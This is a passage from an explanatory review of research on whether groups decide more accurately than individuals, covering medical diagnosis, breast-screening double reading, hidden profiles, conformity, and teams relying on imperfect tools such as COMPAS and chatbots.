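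A later experiment at the same medical school found a smaller benefit. Kämmer, Ernst and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process*, split diagnosis into two tasks and gave both to 109 students, again working alone or in pairs. Pairs scored 51% and individuals 44% on interpreting X-rays, heart traces and blood tests. Pairs scored 49% and individuals 43% on naming the disease from a written summary of already interpreted results. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated the benefit at 5 points. The confidence interval in the 2015 experiment ran from 6 to 30 points, so the true benefit for student pairs may be closer to the bottom of that range.

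Simulated pairs that always used the answer of the member with the higher score on a knowledge test scored 48% on interpretation and 47% on diagnosis, about the same as the real pairs. Simulated pairs that always used the better of their members' two answers scored 59% and 64%. The real pairs therefore seem to have missed some correct answers that one partner could have supplied, which can happen when that partner gives way or doesn't speak up.

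### Qualified doctors and real patients

*Informal peer diagnostic second opinion* (2026) surveyed 338 clinicians at 13 hospitals, and about half reported routinely asking each other for informal advice. Few researchers have tested whether this helps.

The best test so far is a randomised trial in six French emergency departments, *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018). During the cross-checking periods, doctors briefly presented their cases to a colleague three times a day and got feedback. Reviewers who did not know which patients had been treated during those periods then checked the care of 1,680 patients for errors. They found an adverse event, which could be a near miss or serious harm, in 6.4% of patients with cross-checking and 10.7% without it, or one fewer for every 24 patients.

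Most of the reduction was in near misses. Preventable serious events fell by an estimated 29%, but the confidence interval ran from a 57% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that cross-checking prevents serious harm. It also counted medical errors in general, not only wrong diagnoses. Even so, unlike any of the pooling studies, it combined qualified doctors, real patients and ordinary working conditions.

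Another trial with practising clinicians, *Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence*, had a less useful main outcome, which was how confident the clinicians felt. The 28 clinicians entered 509 outpatient cases they were unsure about and received opinions from at least five colleagues on about half of them. These opinions raised confidence in highly uncertain cases. But the student pairs in Berlin were also more confident when they were wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that patients benefited.

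Studies of groups of doctors often do not measure accuracy. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of fifteen studies, lists only six that did.

### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides far more data on qualified professionals, because many countries routinely have two people read each woman's images. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them for further tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration of disputed cases, the recall rate was 4.08%. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 33 of the 46 English centres in a large trial settled disagreements in a group of two or more readers, and the other 13 used a single third reader.

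This procedure spared 5,432 women a recall compared with following the first reader alone. It also found 627 cancers that only the second reader had flagged, 8.9% of the 7,055 detected. The net gain in cancers found may be somewhat smaller, because arbitration may have dismissed some that only the first reader had flagged, and these would be missing from the total.

These extra cancers were also less advanced. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of them, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. Screening aims to find dangerous tumours early, but some early cancers would never have caused harm. The data do not show how many women lived longer because of the second reader.

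A second reader doesn't reduce recalls unless someone reviews the disagreements. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports results from 99,013 Dutch screenings, counting every woman whom either radiologist recalled. Adding the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings, but it also raised false positives from 23.4 to 28.7. The second reader found 82 more cancers and produced 530 more false positives, or more than six per cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader.

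English arbitrators seem more cautious about recalling women than either reader alone. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women in the same programme, the first reader recalled 3.90% of previously screened women and the second 3.61%, but only 3.01% were recalled in the final decision. The lower rate is a benefit only if the women whose recalls were overturned did not have cancer.

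### What consensus meetings miss

Irish radiologists have checked the accuracy of their group decisions by following up the women they decided not to recall. In *Arbitration and Consenus in a National Breast Screening Program*, Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues (2007) examined 128,569 screenings at one centre between 2000 and 2005. In 1,351 cases, one radiologist wanted to recall the woman and the other did not. After discussion, 617 of these women had further tests, which found 72 cancers. The other 734 returned to routine screening, and nine of them later turned out to have cancer.

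On these disputed cases, the meetings therefore caught 72 of 81 known cancers, a sensitivity of 89%, and spared 725 of the 1,270 other women a recall, a specificity of 57%. Recalling everyone would have caught the remaining nine cancers but required 734 more recalls, or about 82 for each extra cancer. The meetings found about one cancer for every nine women they recalled. Whether avoiding those extra recalls was worth missing nine cancers depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall, but the radiologists clearly did much better than chance on cases about which two of their colleagues had disagreed.

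Later results are similar. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a study of 187,333 screenings at a Dublin centre from 2010 to 2014. The two readers disagreed on 1.3% of them. A meeting of three to five radiologists, sometimes including the original readers, recalled 40% of the disputed cases. These recalls led to 108 cancer diagnoses, 9.4% of the centre's total. Radiology Business reports that the meetings missed eight interval cancers. The researchers said records of interval cancers were poor, so the true number may be higher.

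A suspicion carries some information even when a meeting decides it is unfounded. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues compared women whom a consensus meeting had cleared with women whom both radiologists had scored as normal. The women cleared by the meeting had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at a later screening. Part of the difference may arise because women whose images are hard to read are also at higher risk. But a programme that records both groups only as "negative" loses the information that one radiologist was concerned.

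None of this shows which kind of arbitration is best. In *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues kept 26 of the 601 papers their search found and concluded that services had little evidence or guidance to help them choose.

### Forecasts and court decisions

Researchers can also check the accuracy of forecasting teams once the events have happened. They often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a team that gave it an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a team that gave it 60% scores 0.16. Kurvers and colleagues include geopolitical forecasting among the fields in which groups have improved on individuals, and cite a study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of a forecasting tournament. Volunteers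 were randomly assigned to forecast alone or in online teams, and the teams were more accurate. But the forecasters could keep researching and updating their forecasts for weeks, which an emergency doctor cannot do.

Courts are harder to study because there is often no independent way to check whether a panel of judges interpreted a law correctly or chose the right sentence. A reversal by a higher court shows only that other judges disagreed. Some questions that courts decide have definite answers, such as whether a witness is lying, and Kurvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Klein and Epley in which group discussion improved lie detection. Legal scholars have found that judges on the three-member panels of US federal appeals courts vote differently depending on which party's presidents appointed their colleagues. The judges evidently influence one another, but the voting records cannot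 show whether this improves their decisions.

Researchers can still measure consistency. Suppose many judges read the same file and their sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months. If panels of three independent judges average their sentences, the standard deviation falls to 12/√3, or about 7 months. The defendant's sentence then depends less on who hears the case, though averaging cannot remove harshness that all the judges share.

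Doctors face the same difficulty when they decide how to treat a patient. At a cancer treatment meeting, for example, they never find out how the patient would have fared on the treatment they rejected. Kämmer and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they asked whether a wrong diagnosis would still have led to adequate treatment. A doctor who mistakes a pulmonary embolism for a heart attack will still give oxygen and clot-dissolving drugs, but one who mistakes it for pneumonia will give antibiotics and may do harm. Seven emergency specialists rated each wrong diagnosis, and the researchers used the majority's rating when the specialists disagreed. Pooling the students' answers improved their scores on this measure too. But the specialists' ratings were also pooled, so if most of them shared a mistaken belief about treatment, students who made the same mistake would have scored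 as correct.

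## When do colleagues correct one another's biases, and when do they share them?

Groups usually make better judgments than their average member, but a hospital with one excellent diagnostician might want to know whether that doctor would do better with colleagues than alone. That depends partly on who the colleagues are and partly on how they share what they know.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

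The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study, led by Ralf Kurvers, of more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. The researchers calculated each doctor's accuracy, then combined the answers of different doctors by following either the majority or the most confident member. The groups were more accurate than their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy varied widely, the best doctor did better alone, whatever the size of the group.

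A majority vote gives every member the same weight, so two weaker doctors can overrule a stronger one. This helps only if two weaker doctors who agree are more likely to be right than the stronger one. Suppose the best of three doctors is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). If the other two judge independently and are each right two-thirds of the time (2 to 1), their combined odds when they agree are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. The majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as the best doctor alone. If the colleagues are weaker than this, the best doctor should decide alone. If the best doctor is right 90% of the time (9 to 1), each colleague has to be right more than 75% of the time (3 to 1) before a vote helps.

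A group can follow its best doctor only if it knows who that is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. It recommends combining opinions when nobody knows how accurate the readers are, because a group is at least more accurate than its average member. Seniority was a poor substitute for records of accuracy among the general practitioners studied by Blanchard et al. Groups that followed their most experienced member were generally less accurate than single doctors, because the more experienced doctors were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

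Doctors of similar accuracy can correct each other only if they make mistakes on different cases, and their job titles don't reliably show whether they do. A surgeon and an oncologist at a cancer meeting have different specialist training, but they may both rely on the same scan and the same radiologist's report. If the report is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. Even people who examine the evidence themselves are not fully independent. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of several radiologists reading one X-ray, whose quality affects all their opinions.

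In Blanchard's data, pooling doctors' opinions by following the most common diagnosis did badly where many doctors gave the same wrong one. Pooling raised accuracy on eight of nine written cases and lowered it on one. On twelve harder cases played by actors, it lowered accuracy on five. When the doctors had software that listed possible diagnoses early in the consultation, pooling lowered accuracy on only two of the twelve, probably because more individual doctors were right to begin with.

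All of these doctors had the same job, so the study doesn't show whether a panel of mixed professions would have made fewer shared errors. *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee* reports that members of mixed groups mention more of the information that only one of them has, which may be a different advantage of mixed panels.

### Learning from colleagues' estimates

Colleagues can influence one another without meeting. Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, tested whether such influence reduces bias. They showed 840 American clinicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Some saw a white male actor and others a Black female actor, with the same script, clothing and heart trace. Each clinician estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days, for which the best answer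 was 16%, and chose one of four treatments. Guidelines recommended sending the patient to an emergency department, and the most dangerous option was to prescribe a daily aspirin and see the patient again in a week.

Every clinician answered three times, some alone and others in anonymous networks of 40 people, each linked to four others. Before their second and third answers, those in networks saw the average risk estimate of the four people they were linked to. They couldn't see which treatments the others had chosen or talk to them.

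At first, 22% of clinicians recommended the emergency department for the white man and 14% recommended it for the Black woman, although their risk estimates were about equally accurate for both. In the networks, the share recommending it for the Black woman rose to 27%, and the difference between the two patients was not statistically significant. Clinicians who reconsidered alone hardly changed their recommendations, and the difference between the patients persisted. Across both patients, the share of clinicians choosing the most dangerous option fell by 11.8 percentage points in the networks and by 1.6 points among those working alone.

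This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the networks eliminated racial bias. The patients differed in sex as well as race, and each appeared in only one video, so clinicians may have reacted to something else about the actors. The researchers ran only seven trials, so they could easily have missed a remaining gap. Almost three-quarters of the clinicians in the networks still failed to choose the recommended treatment for the Black woman.

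A larger experiment used the same method to study medical errors in general. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested 2,941 clinicians on seven written cases, though most saw only one. The cases included heart problems, back pain and diabetes. On a 100-point scale, the accuracy of risk estimates rose by 5.0 points in the networks and by 2.5 among clinicians working alone. The share of correct treatment choices rose by 7.3 percentage points in the networks and by 4.3 among those working alone.

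The clinicians who were least accurate at the start improved the most. In the least accurate quarter, the share of correct treatment choices rose from 23% to 35% in the networks and from 25% to 32% among those working alone. In the most accurate quarter, accuracy fell by 3.2 points in the networks and 2.6 points among those working alone, so seeing other people's estimates did them little harm.

Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to accurate clinicians changing their estimates less than inaccurate ones. Suppose the true risk is 16%, and one clinician estimates 16% and another 60%. If each moves halfway towards the other, their average stays at 38%. But if the first moves only a tenth of the way, to 20.4%, and the second moves halfway, to 38%, the average falls to 29.2%, which is closer to the true risk.

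In both experiments, clinicians with larger initial errors made larger changes. This could happen even if the accurate clinicians didn't know they were right, because someone with an extreme estimate is usually further from the average of their peers and so has more reason to move. If most people in a network shared a mistake, the same process would pull an accurate outlier towards it.

These networks are closer to repeated pooling than to deliberation, because the clinicians exchanged numbers without reasons. Anyone who noticed something the others had missed could not tell them.

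### Facts that only one member knows

Sometimes a group can reach the right answer only by talking, because no way of combining the members' first opinions would produce it. Suppose three doctors are deciding whether a breathless patient has pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, and assume for simplicity that every fact counts equally.

| Fact | Who knows it | Diagnosis it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a fever | All three doctors | Pneumonia |
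| The patient has a cough | All three doctors | Pneumonia |
| The patient had a blood clot years ago | Family doctor | Pulmonary embolism |
| The patient has just taken a long flight | Emergency doctor | Pulmonary embolism |
| One of the patient's calves is swollen | Ward doctor | Pulmonary embolism |

All the doctors know the same two facts that favour pneumonia, and each also knows one fact that favours an embolism, so they would vote unanimously for pneumonia. But together they know three facts that favour an embolism. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

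The doctors need to share several facts before anyone changes their mind. If the family doctor mentions the old clot, the other two know two facts for each diagnosis. If the emergency doctor then mentions the flight, the ward doctor has more evidence for an embolism than for pneumonia, but the other two are undecided. All three favour an embolism only after the ward doctor mentions the swollen calf.

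Facts that everyone knows are also more likely to come up. If each doctor has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, then a fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. The three facts that favour an embolism all come up in only 0.4³ = 6% of discussions.

Real doctors also tend to discuss information they already share. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases. All three physicians knew some of the facts, and the other facts were split among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the facts that everyone knew, and they brought them up earlier. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) found the same in a later experiment. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795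 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time on information that their members already share.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option when the facts were split among their members than when every member had all of them. This result doesn't show how groups compare with individuals. A single doctor who knew only one of the three facts favouring an embolism would also choose pneumonia, so a group that shares some of its facts may still do better than one doctor alone.

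Psychologists disagree about why groups fail. If the main problem is that people don't mention what they know, a longer or more thorough discussion should solve it. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, found that people often fail even when they have all the facts. Participants received part of the information about some job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. They still hardly ever chose the best candidate. They seem to have judged the new facts by the preference they had already formed.

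Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, argue that both problems matter. In their preliminary data, discussions fell short because groups exchanged too little information of any kind, not because they favoured facts everyone knew. Assigning someone to argue against the emerging choice can help, although *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that it also caused more personal conflict.

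Researchers design these experiments so that the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. In a hospital, the widely known facts will often point to the right answer, so a panel that discusses little else will do no harm. Nobody knows how common hidden profiles are in practice. They seem most likely when each member sees the patient separately, as in the example, and less likely when everyone reads the same file.

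### An AI team member with some of the facts

A program with access to the whole file could supply the facts that members fail to mention. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student knew only some of these facts, and what they knew usually made another candidate look better.

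| Team | What the chatbot knew | Teams that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | No chatbot | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three students and a chatbot | All the facts | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two students and a chatbot | The facts a third student would have had | 8 of 28 (29%) |

Teams without the chatbot chose the best candidate barely more often than the 25% expected from guessing. They mentioned 58% of the facts that everyone knew and 39% of the facts that only some members knew. Teams whose chatbot had all the facts mentioned 82% of the first kind and 79% of the second. But this chatbot also recommended the best candidate, and about 79% of these teams followed its recommendation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra facts from the effect of following good advice.

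The chatbot that, like a human member, had only some of the facts recommended one of the wrong candidates. About 41% of the teams followed it. The other teams avoided over-reliance, but many chose a different wrong candidate. In all eight teams that got the answer right, at least one student had preferred the best candidate before the discussion.

The students in these teams had to ignore the chatbot's recommendation, which was wrong, but use true facts that only the chatbot had. This was harder than simply accepting or rejecting its advice. They asked the chatbot to repeat its information more often than the other teams did, and they questioned it more, but this did not lead to better decisions. Zercher and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted facts that no other team member could confirm.

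The result may not apply to professionals with newer software. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, an early model, and the researchers did not tell the students how much information it had. The teams whose chatbot had less information also had only two human members, who may have discussed the choice differently than three would have.

### Giving more weight to confident members

Members of a panel can tell one another how sure they are instead of comparing all their facts. In theory, the panel should then give the most weight to the most confident members. Meyen and colleagues illustrate this weighting with three students judging a criminal case. One is 76% sure that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure that the suspect is guilty. A simple majority would find the suspect guilty.

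A group can take confidence into account by converting each member's probability into odds and combining them. The first student's odds for innocence are 0.76/0.24 = 3.17, and each of the other two has odds for guilt of 0.51/0.49 = 1.04. Multiplying the two odds for guilt gives only 1.08. Dividing 3.17 by 1.08 gives odds of about 2.9 to 1 for innocence, or a probability of about 75%. Statisticians often add the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives the same result. The method is optimal if the members judge independently and their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

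Real groups do something similar. Meyen and colleagues had seven groups of three students watch sequences of red and blue disks and guess which of two coins had produced them. The groups' decisions after discussion were about as accurate as this calculation predicted, and more accurate than a simple majority vote would have been. But the groups weighted their members more equally than the calculation did, and were less confident in their decisions than it predicted.

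An experiment by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) suggests why sharing confidence works better among people of similar ability. Pairs looked for a faint visual target and talked when they disagreed. Pairs whose members were similarly good at the task beat their better member, but very unequal pairs did worse than their better member. Bahrami's model uses sensitivity to measure how well someone detects faint differences. If two people have sensitivities a and b, the pair has a sensitivity of (a + b)/√2. Two equal members therefore improve by about 41%, but if the weaker member has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the stronger member. The model assumes that people can communicate how sure they feel, but not how reliable that feeling is.

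Confidence is also misleading when most people are wrong. Koriat (2012) paired people who had not spoken to each other and took the more confident person's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was more often mistaken, because confidence depended on how popular an answer was rather than whether it was true. Giving more weight to confident people would therefore make a shared bias worse.

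The medical evidence is mixed on whether confidence is a useful guide to accuracy. In Blanchard's study, more confident general practitioners were more often right on the written cases, but not on the cases played by actors, and following the most confident doctor helped only slightly. Confidence was more useful in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, in which non-experts judged images of skin. The researchers treated unusually slow answers as a sign of low confidence, and including them made small groups less accurate.

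### Conformity, polarisation and deference to seniors

Conformity means going along with others despite one's own judgement. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. People who answered alone almost never made mistakes, but those who heard the actors followed them about a third of the time. They conformed much less when one other person gave the correct answer.

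Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 133 experiments using Asch's line-judgment task provides strong evidence that people conform. It is less clear how often professionals conform in ways that harm patients. Asch's participants had no time to discuss the lines and nothing to lose by giving a wrong answer. A radiologist who changes an opinion after hearing a colleague's may be conforming, or may have learned something.

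In group polarisation, discussion tends to make a group more extreme in the direction its members already favoured. A panel that slightly prefers surgery might come to prefer it strongly. Much of the research concerns risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 33 articles from five decades of conflicting research and found that, overall, groups made riskier choices than individuals.

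A group's view can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. Suppose three doctors are each 70% sure that a tumour is malignant, starting from even odds and using independent evidence. Their individual odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and their combined odds are 2.33³ = 12.7, so after pooling their evidence they should be about 93% sure. If all three formed their opinion from the same scan, they should still be only 70% sure. Polarisation is an error when members count the same evidence several times. Researchers have documented polarisation quite well, but there is little evidence on how often it makes a professional panel less accurate.

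Deferring to senior colleagues is useful if they are more accurate, but Blanchard's results show that experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. Deference can also spread one person's mistake. In Centola's experiments, every clinician was linked to the same number of others, so nobody could influence the whole network directly. Centola and colleagues point out that information in real hospitals often flows through a few senior people, and that earlier studies found such networks can amplify an individual's errors. In the Scottish screening data, second readers agreed more often with experienced first readers, which fits this concern, but the data showed no effect on the number of cancers found. The evidence that deference harms patients is therefore mostly indirect.

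The evidence for groupthink is weaker still. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* defines it as a competent group making a poor decision because of a flawed process and strong pressure to conform. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea in the 1970s from political failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. But he started with decisions that had gone badly, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to find signs of conformity. Closely knit groups with a strong leader also make many good decisions. One of the theory's main predictions was that such groups decide worse, but later experiments did not consistently find this. Conformity and failure to share information are real problems, but there is little reason to think they occur together as a single syndrome.

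### When argument improves reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people can reason better together than apart, even though they are easily influenced. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, and that people are uncritical of their own reasons but good at finding faults in other people's. On this view, someone who thinks alone will mostly collect support for a first impression, while a group whose members disagree and want the right answer will do better.

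The best evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Most people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

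Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students solved such a puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If 9% of people can solve it alone, only about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would include such a person by chance. Many groups therefore seem to have found an answer through discussion that none of their members would have found alone.

But once someone explains the answer to this puzzle, the others can check that it is right. The meta-analysis that Jarrett describes also found that groups did better on problems with a correct answer than when they sought a consensus opinion. Medical diagnosis lies between the two, because a correct answer exists but a doctor often can't prove it to colleagues until a biopsy or the course of the disease confirms it.

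Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants dismissed facts that conflicted with their first preference, which also seems to count against Mercier and Sperber. However, the participants only read a discussion, so they could not ask questions and nobody challenged their reasons. The two findings are compatible if facts alone rarely change people's minds but a colleague who challenges their reasons sometimes does.

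Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some of them then formed groups of five, discussed the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 individual estimates. Members of a group could correct one another's mistakes, and those mistakes could not spread to other groups because the groups did not talk to one another. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show that four hospital panels would do equally well with a difficult diagnosis.

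### Conditions for a more accurate group

The ratings below refer to the evidence that each condition makes a group's decisions more accurate.

| Condition | Evidence | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Members make different errors | Well supported | The mathematics is clear, and pooling fails on cases where many doctors make the same mistake |
| Members are similarly accurate, if the aim is to beat the best one | Well supported | Studies of breast, skin and spine images agree, though they pooled answers without discussion |
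| Members share facts that only they know | Well supported | Many experiments agree, but most use invented cases |
| Members argue about a problem whose answer they can check | Well supported | Groups do far better than individuals on logic puzzles |
| Members discuss a diagnosis they can't yet check | Mixed | Pairs of students improved, but by very different amounts in two experiments |
| Members see the estimates of several equally influential peers | Mixed | Two large experiments found modest gains, using videos or written cases |
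| More confident members get more weight | Mixed | This helps only when confidence reflects accuracy |
| Members are free from pressure to conform | Mixed | The pressure is real, but its effect on professional decisions is uncertain |
| Members come from different professions | Weak | They may know different facts, but they can still make the same errors |
| Senior members get more weight | Weak | This lowered accuracy among general practitioners |
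| Members are not a closely knit group | Weak | Experiments on groupthink have given inconsistent results |

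## Does working in a group protect people from following a faulty tool?

Software can remove several of the conditions that help groups catch errors at once. Colleagues who would have made different mistakes may all make the tool's mistake, and people who would have argued may not bother once a program has given an answer. But a second person may also notice a program's error that the first missed. Only a few experiments have compared individuals and groups using the same imperfect tool, and their results conflict.

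### Flight crews

The oldest of these tests is a second experiment in Skitka's report for NASA, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published as a journal article in 2000. It used the flight simulation described earlier, with an aid that announced events and gave directives, but 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot followed the target with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

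The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives. Adding a second person did not significantly change either average.

In theory, a second person should have helped a lot. Missing 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of 31%. If two students watched independently and either could alert the other, both would miss an event only 0.31² = 9.6% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. Likewise, pairs would have followed 1.8 wrong directives instead of 3.25. These estimates assume that every event is equally easy to notice, so the benefit to expect is somewhat smaller. With 48 individuals and 48 pairs, the experiment would probably have detected a benefit of the size calculated here but could easily have missed a reduction of half an error.

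Teaching students about omission and commission errors beforehand did more to keep them from following wrong directives than working with a colleague did. Students with this training followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.31 among students told only that they must check every directive and 3.84 among students given the ordinary instructions. Showing the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen had no effect. The students taught about errors still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and no form of training reduced omission errors.

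A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested professional pilots in two-person crews. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot prevents some automation bias errors.

### Predicting who will reoffend

More than two decades later, Chiang, Lu and colleagues ran a larger comparison using a task that has no gauge to check (*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, 2023). They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants saw eight facts, such as age, criminal record and current charge, along with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used.

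Of the participants, 93 decided alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups, which discussed each case in an online chatroom until they agreed. The researchers wanted groups of three, but dropouts left 43 groups with two members. Everyone first practised on cases where they learned the true outcome. COMPAS was right on 62.5% of these practice cases, but on only 56.7% of the 30 cases from which the researchers drew the real test.

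| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made a correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. Groups over-relied on advice more often and under-relied on it less often, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Individuals followed correct advice 63% of the time and wrong advice 53% of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. Groups followed correct advice 76% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, a gap of 8 points.

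The extra reliance did little damage because COMPAS was right slightly more than half the time. Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals on the 56.7% of cases where it was right and 15 points less accurate on the 43.3% where it was wrong, for a net gain of about 1 point (0.567 × 13 − 0.433 × 15). If groups and individuals followed another tool at the same rates as they followed COMPAS, groups would be about 10 points more accurate than individuals if the tool was right on 90% of cases, and about 4 points less accurate if it was right on 40%.

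Chiang and colleagues measured reliance on COMPAS by how often participants agreed with it, but did not record what participants thought before seeing its prediction. Some of the agreement must therefore be coincidence. In a separate pilot study, however, people judged the same cases without COMPAS, and their judgments matched its predictions only 42.3% of the time, far less than those of the individuals or groups who saw the predictions.

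The groups had some advantages. When they correctly overruled COMPAS, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale). They were also about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, at 56.9% and 58.7%, while individuals were right on only 48.4% of Black defendants, about 14 points fewer than for white defendants. The groups' similar accuracy is striking because COMPAS itself was biased. It wrongly predicted that 44% of the Black defendants in the test who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 11% of the white defendants who did not. But the racial gap in accuracy was the only one of several fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly.

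### The tool as starting point and tie-breaker

The chat logs contain some possible reasons why groups followed COMPAS more. A "risk analysis bot" posted the COMPAS prediction as the first message in each discussion, and many groups started from there. One group opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." Some members cited COMPAS to support a view they already held, or reposted its prediction to remind the others. When a group could not agree, members sometimes settled the case by going with the prediction. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," and a member who had leaned the other way gave in.

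The way groups settled disagreements could alone explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose two people each side with COMPAS on 60% of cases, as the individuals did, and judge independently. Both side with it on 36% of cases, both oppose it on 16%, and they disagree on 48%. If they tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would follow COMPAS on 36% + 24% = 60% of cases, no more than an individual. If they settled three-quarters of their disagreements in its favour, they would follow it on 72%, close to the 73% that Chiang and colleagues observed. Under the same rule, pairs would follow COMPAS on 75% of cases where it was right and 65% where it was wrong, compared with 76% and 68% for the real groups.

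The match doesn't prove that this is what happened. The COMPAS prediction may also have acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. But the individuals saw the prediction just as early as the groups did, so anchoring explains the difference between them only if discussion strengthened it. Discussion could also weaken anchoring, since a colleague may bring up a different view.

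Some groups rejected the prediction after one member objected. In one case, COMPAS predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and the first person to write thought it could go either way. Another member disagreed with the prediction because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups defer to the tool when their members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and overrule it when somebody has a strong one.

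Choosing group members who think differently might help. The researchers classified 13 groups as cognitively diverse because their members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in opposing ways in an earlier session. These groups followed COMPAS in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were not reliably more accurate. They were also less even-handed on one measure. When two defendants differed only in race, the diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend.

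These findings are tentative because only 13 groups were diverse. It was also easier for smaller groups to count as diverse, since a pair needed only its two members to differ, while a trio needed all three to differ from one another. The diverse groups' lower reliance might therefore be partly due to their size.

### Logic puzzles

Natali and colleagues found the opposite of Chiang's result in an experiment with logic puzzles. A simulated chatbot gave an answer and an explanation for each of 19 puzzles and was right on 13 (68%). The researchers made its first nine answers correct to build trust, and its six errors came among the last ten. For each puzzle, every student first spent a minute working alone and recorded an answer.

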